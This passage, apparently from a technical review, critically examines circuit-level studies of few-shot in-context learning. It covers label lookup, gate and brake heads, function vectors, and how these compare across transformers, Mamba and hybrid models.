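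Gao and Gao also say that in all three models the slot holds the label in its values and the sentence's class in its keys. Their table of effects gives separate figures for keys and values only for Qwen. For Llama, the only label-swap result in that table comes from patching the label tokens in every layer, which reproduces the swap in any transformer. There is better evidence that Llama stores the class at the label tokens. When one sentence changed class, patching those tokens in layers 7 to 13 or layers 14 to 20 reproduced most of the effect, while patching them in earlier or later layers reproduced very little.

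### What attention forces and what training decides

To judge which differences between models matter, Gao and Gao separate the parts of the account that follow from attention from those that depend on training. They argue that a softmax must put its weight somewhere, so some position has to act as the sink, and that a head can look up a class stored at a label token only through that token's key. They expect these parts in every transformer that does the task, and would consider the account false if a fourth model lacked them. Which heads do each job, how many there are, which layers they occupy and how strong the gate is all depend on training.

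Stating in advance what would refute the account is useful, but the first list overstates what attention forces a model to do. A softmax makes the weights add up to one, but a head with nothing to find could do this by spreading its attention evenly. A model could also store the class at the arrow before the label instead of at the label token, and blocking experiments in Llama 3 suggest that some information does take other routes. Gao and Gao also list a large population of readers as forced, though one or two readers were enough in the small transformers they trained. These parts are better described as what attention requires of a model that uses this particular lookup.

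Gao and Gao count a result as replicated if it has the same sign in another model, its interval excludes zero, and the matched control shows no real effect. The effect sizes need not match, and they differ by up to a factor of three. By this standard, most of the account holds in both other models, but Gao and Gao left some steps untested. For example, they did not measure whether the gate lowers the sink's score in Llama.

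### The repeat detector

Llama's gate is much weaker than Qwen's. When no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label 67 per cent of the time. A different group of heads also affects its readers. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores, attention in the middle-layer readers moved from the sink to the slots, and the margin rose by about a nat. So in Llama, heads that look like induction heads help suppress the lookup.

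The duplicate-token heads should do the opposite, detecting a repeated label and opening the lookup. Removing them made prompts with and without repeated labels look more alike along the gate direction in all three models, as the account predicts. The effect on the answer was less consistent:

- In Qwen3-4B, removing them lowered the margin on repeated-label prompts by 0.28 nats, and adding the gate signal restored it to within 0.04 nats of normal.
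- In SmolLM3, removing them raised the margin by 0.90 nats. With the gate signal added as well, the rise was 0.69, so the signal apparently gave no further help.
- In Llama, removing them lowered the margin by 0.39 nats.

Gao and Gao don't count Llama's result as a success, although it looks like one. Their table for these two models doesn't separate prompts with repeated labels from those without, so it can't show whether the lookup closed when it should have. They suggest that ablating the heads also removes other information the heads carry. They conclude that the link from these heads to the gate signal holds in all three models, but the link to behaviour holds only in Qwen.

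The next step, from the gate signal to the readers' attention queries, replicates better. Removing the signal from those queries cancelled 37 to 79 per cent of its effect in Llama and 12 to 46 per cent in SmolLM3, depending on the signal's strength. As a control, removing a random direction cancelled none of the effect.

### Model size and flipped labels

Size affects how a model responds when the demonstrations contradict the meaning of the labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the demonstrations should then score well below 50 per cent. Large models did, while the accuracy of small models fell only slightly. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing,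 even when every label was flipped.

Gao and Gao looked for the cause in four Qwen3 base models. At each size, they removed the heads in the upper half of the network one at a time and tested the model with natural labels such as "animal" and "food", the same labels flipped, and arbitrary labels. As before, *R* is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and *P* is the part that follows word meaning, so the margin with flipped labels is *R* − *P*. All figures are in nats.

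| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| *P* | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Summed effect of readers | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Summed hold of brakes on word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The smallest model has no preference on average, because the effects of the demonstrations and the word meanings cancel out. The largest favours the demonstrated label by about a nat. All four models contain readers, brakes and a gate that responds to steering, so this difference doesn't depend on a part that appears only in large models.

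Gao and Gao attribute much of the change to the brakes. They say that, of everything they measured, only the brakes' effect on word meaning rises with the flipped-label margin at every size. Their table contradicts this second claim, since the readers' summed effect, *R* and *P* also rise at every size. With four models from one family, almost any measure that grows with size will track the margin.

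A better comparison is the proportion of word meaning that the brakes remove. If the effects of removing single heads add up, *P* without any brakes would be *P* + *B*, where *B* is the brakes' summed hold:

```
share removed = B / (P + B)

0.6B:   1.73 / (1.10 + 1.73) = 0.61
1.7B:   2.06 / (1.58 + 2.06) = 0.57
4B:     3.61 / (2.52 + 3.61) = 0.59
8B:     4.03 / (2.85 + 4.03) = 0.59
```

The brakes help models of every size follow flipped labels, and they remove about the same share at each size. The main change is that *R* grows 3.6-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while *P* grows only 2.6-fold.

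The head counts are less informative than these totals. Gao and Gao counted a head as a brake if removing it raised the margin and the 95 per cent interval for the increase was above zero. They found 13 brakes in each of the two smaller models, 56 in the 4B model and 32 in the 8B model, after testing 288 heads in each smaller model and 640 in each larger one. Even if no head had a real effect, about 7 heads in each smaller model and 16 in each larger one would meet this criterion by chance.

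The four models may not be independent tests either. The 4B and 8B models have their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes at the same positions. The 0.6B and 1.7B models also share the positions of their two strongest brakes and nine readers. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads with the same number would not normally have the same role in separately trained models. Gao and Gao can't say whether the cause is the initial weights, the order of the training data or something about the task.

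*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues instead that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't learn flipped labels. The findings may differ partly because that study scores the model's actual output, while Gao and Gao compare the probabilities of two labels. Even with an average preference of 1.05 nats for the demonstrated label, a model could still answer many individual prompts incorrectly.

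### After instruction tuning

Most people use models that companies have trained further to follow instructions, and the same heads still do the retrieval in one such model. Gao and Gao took the 189 heads they had found in the base Qwen3-4B and tested them in its instruction-tuned version. With arbitrary labels, keeping only these heads at the last arrow gave a margin at or above the intact model's. Removing them did as much harm as removing every head there, about 0.6 nats for one label pair and 1.0 for the other.

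With meaningful labels, *R* rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and *P* from 2.52 to 6.75. Both grew by a factor of about two and a half, so the demonstrations and word meaning still have similar weight in the tuned model. The increase seems specific to labels with meanings. With arbitrary labels, removing every head reduced the margin by about as much as it had in the base model. If training had simply made the model more confident in all its answers, that margin should have increased too.

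Gao and Gao describe the change as stronger braking. Removing the unnamed heads in layers 16 to 27 raised *P* by about 2 nats in the base model and 4.9 in the tuned model. But the rise was about 80 per cent of *P* in the base model and 70 per cent in the tuned model, so it did not grow relative to *P*.

The circuit also became less complete: the 189 heads alone kept 79 per cent of *R*, down from nearly all of it in the base model. The interval for the loss runs from 0.11 to 3.07 nats, so other heads may contribute very little or a great deal. The test covered only one model and short lists of demonstrations, so it doesn't show how tuned models handle instructions or conversations.

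### The order in which the parts appear

OLMo-2 is a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of the 1B model and five of the 7B model, with thirty prompts of each kind per checkpoint. They measured three abilities:

1. **Copying a repeated label.** Both models did this at every checkpoint.
2. **Withholding a label when none repeats.** The 1B model gave a label on 60 to 73 per cent of these prompts at the first three checkpoints and on 3 to 17 per cent at the last three. The change came between 315 and 839 billion tokens of training. The 7B model was already down to 17 per cent at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens.
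3. **Choosing the label by class.** The 7B model favoured the right label by 630 billion tokens. The 1B model never did, even after 4 trillion.

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts appear in this order because a model needs something to copy before it can usefully switch copying off, and needs stored classes before it can match them. But the full order combines results from two models, since copying appears before withholding only in the 1B model and class matching appears last only in the 7B model.

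The third measurement is also flawed, because Gao and Gao took it from prompts where every label appears once, and on those prompts a closed gate should stop the model from reading the slots. They argue that the 1B model never develops readers and so never learns the task. A negative margin on these prompts fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model whose lookup works only when labels repeat. Small size can't fully explain the 1B model's result, because the 0.6B Qwen3 model has readers and favours the right arbitrary label on prompts with twelve demonstrations.

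Removing the duplicate-token heads from the trained 1B model also had the opposite effect to the one in Qwen. It made the model label 73 per cent of prompts without repeats, up from 17. The trained 7B model behaved like Qwen. Gao and Gao also tried six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but all performed at chance, so they could learn nothing about the order from them.

### Transformers with weak function vectors

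The effect of function vectors also varies between transformers. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether adding them to prompts with shuffled labels would restore accuracy. They built each vector from the top two per cent of FV heads, added it a third of the way through the layers, and averaged the results over 40 tasks. Adding the vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B.

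They suggest that the cause may be the size of the model's heads, since a wider head has more room to encode a task. Each head in Pythia 2.8B has 80 dimensions, and they say 128 is usual for models of similar size. Consistent with this, the highest FV scores came from Pythia 1B and 1.4B, whose heads have 256 and 128 dimensions respectively.

The conjecture doesn't fit the other models well. GPT-2 XL has 1.6 billion parameters and heads with only 64 dimensions, yet its function vectors worked. If what matters is head size relative to model size, Pythia 6.9B should do worse than Pythia 2.8B, because its heads are only 1.6 times as wide while it has about 2.5 times as many parameters. Llama 2 also fits poorly, because its FV scores were low but its vectors still restored accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt call the evidence preliminary. Training versions of one model that differ only in head size would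 test the conjecture directly.

A function vector can also fail because of how researchers add it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without demonstrations. The paper suggests that the vectors may have been too weak for later layers, because the residual stream grows through the network and Gemma 3 normalises its activations differently. If so, the models might represent the task in the usual way and need only a larger vector.

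### A memory of fixed size

A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the prompt. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a state, a list of numbers whose length never changes, and updates it at each token:

```
hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ      update the state
yₜ = Cₜ hₜ                read from the state
```

Here *xₜ* is the input at token *t*, *hₜ* is the state and *yₜ* is the output. *Aₜ* controls how much of the old state to keep, *Bₜ* what to write and *Cₜ* what to read. Mamba computes all three from the current input, so it can store one token and ignore the next. A made-up state with a single number shows both the benefit and the cost:

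```
token      A      B     x     new state
"bar"      0      1     4     4
"the"      1      0     7     4
"foo"      0.5    1     3     5
```

The state ignores "the". But after "foo", it contains only the number 5, and nothing later in the model can recover the 4 and the 3 separately. A real state has many numbers and can store many items separately, but its capacity doesn't grow with the prompt.

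Mamba can nonetheless learn from demonstrations. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 27 tasks, such as translation and naming capitals, with five demonstrations each. The 2.8-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-J and Pythia models, and came close to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. In separate tests on linear regression, small Mamba models matched transformers, while S4, an older state-space model that applies the same update to every token, did much worse, so Mamba's ability to choose what to store seems important.

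Mamba's mechanism partly resembles a transformer's. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba performs induction by mixing each token with its neighbours through a convolution, which acts as a previous-token head, and storing the result in the state for later tokens to query. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found a similar mechanism in Mamba models trained to recall pairs, though most stored the pair one token later than a transformer would. Induction in Mamba may need more text to become effective, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). These studies cover recall of literal tokens, so they don't show how Mamba identifies a task or matches sentences by class.

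### Function vectors in Mamba and hybrid models

Shenran Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in these architectures. They compared three transformers, two state-space models, and two hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers, all with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. One hybrid, Zamba2, has 37 Mamba2 layers and 6 attention layers. The other, Hymba, runs 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in parallel in each of its 32 layers and averages the attention and Mamba outputs.

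There were two kinds of task. Seventeen came from Todd and colleagues' collection, including antonyms and capitals, where the model has to retrieve an answer from its weights. Sixteen required understanding a text, such as detecting hate speech or judging sentiment. For the second kind they also ran a version that consistently replaced each right label with a wrong one. These are the scores without demonstrations and with sixteen:

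| Model | Type | Retrieval | Text understanding | Text understanding, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 24.8 → 68.0 | 33.8 → 48.6 | 37.7 → 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Transformer | 36.1 → 69.6 | 27.7 → 38.1 | 38.5 → 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Transformer | 24.2 → 72.7 | 28.7 → 37.9 | 35.6 → 43.6 |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 | 35.2 → 42.4 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | State-space | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 | 35.8 → 40.3 |
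| Hymba-1.5B | Hybrid | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 | 34.6 → 42.3 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | Hybrid | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 | 34.4 → 40.9 |

All seven models clearly learned the retrieval tasks. Wang and colleagues also conclude that all of them learned the flipped labels, which would be surprising for such small models. The macro-F1 scores, which average a measure of accuracy over the classes, support this only weakly. On a balanced task with two classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33, and one that guesses at random scores 50. A rise from 35 to 42 might mean only that the model has begun to vary its answers.

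To find FV heads, Wang and colleagues followed Todd and colleagues' procedure in every model except Gemma. They scored each head by the change in the right answer's logit, not its probability. In the state-space layers, they treated each Mamba2 head like an attention head. Mamba doesn't divide its layers into heads, so they treated each layer as a single head.

They then added the average outputs of the top 2 to 20 per cent of heads to prompts without demonstrations. On the retrieval tasks, this improved performance in the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids, but hardly at all in Mamba2. In a second test, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages over all the tasks of the same kind. This ablation affected Mamba2 about as much as the other models.

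So Mamba2 relies on these heads, but moving their outputs to another prompt doesn't make it do the task. Quirke found the same pattern in arithmetic heads, where removal did damage but moving the output had no useful effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba2's heads are too narrow for any one to capture a task, which resembles Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture about Pythia 2.8B. Head size also makes Mamba and Mamba2 hard to compare, because a "head" in Mamba is a whole layer, while a head in Mamba2 is a small part of one. Combining the heads in each Mamba2 layer into a single unit would show whether the difference comes from the model or from what counts as a head.

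In both hybrids, the attention layers contained most of the strong FV heads. Adding outputs from the attention heads alone improved retrieval a lot, while adding those from the state-space heads alone improved it slightly. The state-space heads still matter in Hymba, where using both kinds of head worked better than using attention heads alone. In Hymba's Mamba stream, removing heads outside the top 20 per cent also did more damage than removing the top heads, so the FV score misses some heads that are important to the model's performance.

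Adding function vectors helped much less on text-understanding tasks, where gains were small and uneven and scores fell for Qwen2.5 and for the hybrids' state-space streams. Wang and colleagues conclude that function vectors aren't central to these tasks, which fits the evidence that models store the rules for classification at the label tokens. But demonstrations barely improved the performance of Mamba, Mamba2 and Zamba2 on these tasks, so those three models showed little few-shot learning for any vector to reproduce.

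Retrieval and text understanding mostly relied on different heads. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, the top two per cent of heads for each kind of task had none in common. In Mamba, the two lists may have shared only one head, even though they overlapped by 100 per cent at the 4 per cent cut-off. The overlaps at successive cut-offs (100, 50, 33 and 25 per cent) are what lists of one, two, three and four heads would give if they had a single head in common.

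Wang and colleagues studied only function vectors, and they note that they couldn't control what the models had trained on. They also scored the heads on 25 samples with a single random seed. The result for hybrids is more convincing because it comes from comparing attention and state-space layers inside the same model.

### Which parts of the lookup need softmax?

None of these experiments tested a state-space model for slots, readers or a gate, so what follows is an inference from how the architectures work.

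Matching a query to a stored class doesn't require softmax. Suppose that complaints have the code +1 and compliments −1, and that the model adds each label to its state, multiplied by the code of the sentence before it. After two complaints labelled "bar" and two compliments labelled "foo":

```
state = 2·bar − 2·foo

query is a complaint (+1):     +2·bar − 2·foo    ->  bar
query is a compliment (−1):    −2·bar + 2·foo    ->  foo
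query has no class (0):         0                ->  nothing
```

This state stores keys and values together and no longer has a separate slot for each demonstration, but the model still answers correctly. Task vectors don't seem to need softmax either, since *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* shows theoretically that they arise in simplified transformers with linear attention.

The gate that Gao and Gao describe does need softmax, or another rule that makes positions compete for a fixed amount of attention, because it lowers the sink's score to leave more attention for the slots. In the example above, a query with no class gets nothing back, so the model needs no sink. A state-space model could still have a signal for repeated labels, but the signal would have to act differently, for instance by changing what *Cₜ* reads from the state. Gao and Gao's formula for how attention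 divides among the slots would not apply either.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) concerns a "state sink" in Mamba-2. It can't arise for the same reason as a transformer's attention sink, because nothing in Mamba-2 forces the weights over earlier tokens to add up to one. The brakes are easier to imagine in any architecture, since a component can suppress a recent label however the model retrieved it.

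### Mixture-of-experts and frontier models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in some or all layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. A search of arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no circuit-level study of few-shot learning in such a model. Research on these models often covers other topics, such as which experts become active and which tokens trigger them (*What Gets Activated*, 2026).

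Attention heads in mixture-of-experts models work in the usual way, so readers and writers could exist there too. The role of the late MLPs is less certain. In Qwen3-4B, they carry about two fifths of the readers' effect on some prompts, and in a mixture-of-experts model that share could pass through different experts depending on the label or query. Replacing an MLP's output with its average would also mix the outputs of experts that never process the same token.

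None of the circuit studies described here tests a frontier model from 2026. The lookup evidence comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the function-vector evidence from models with up to 70 billion. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on closed models, because ablation and patching require access to the activations.
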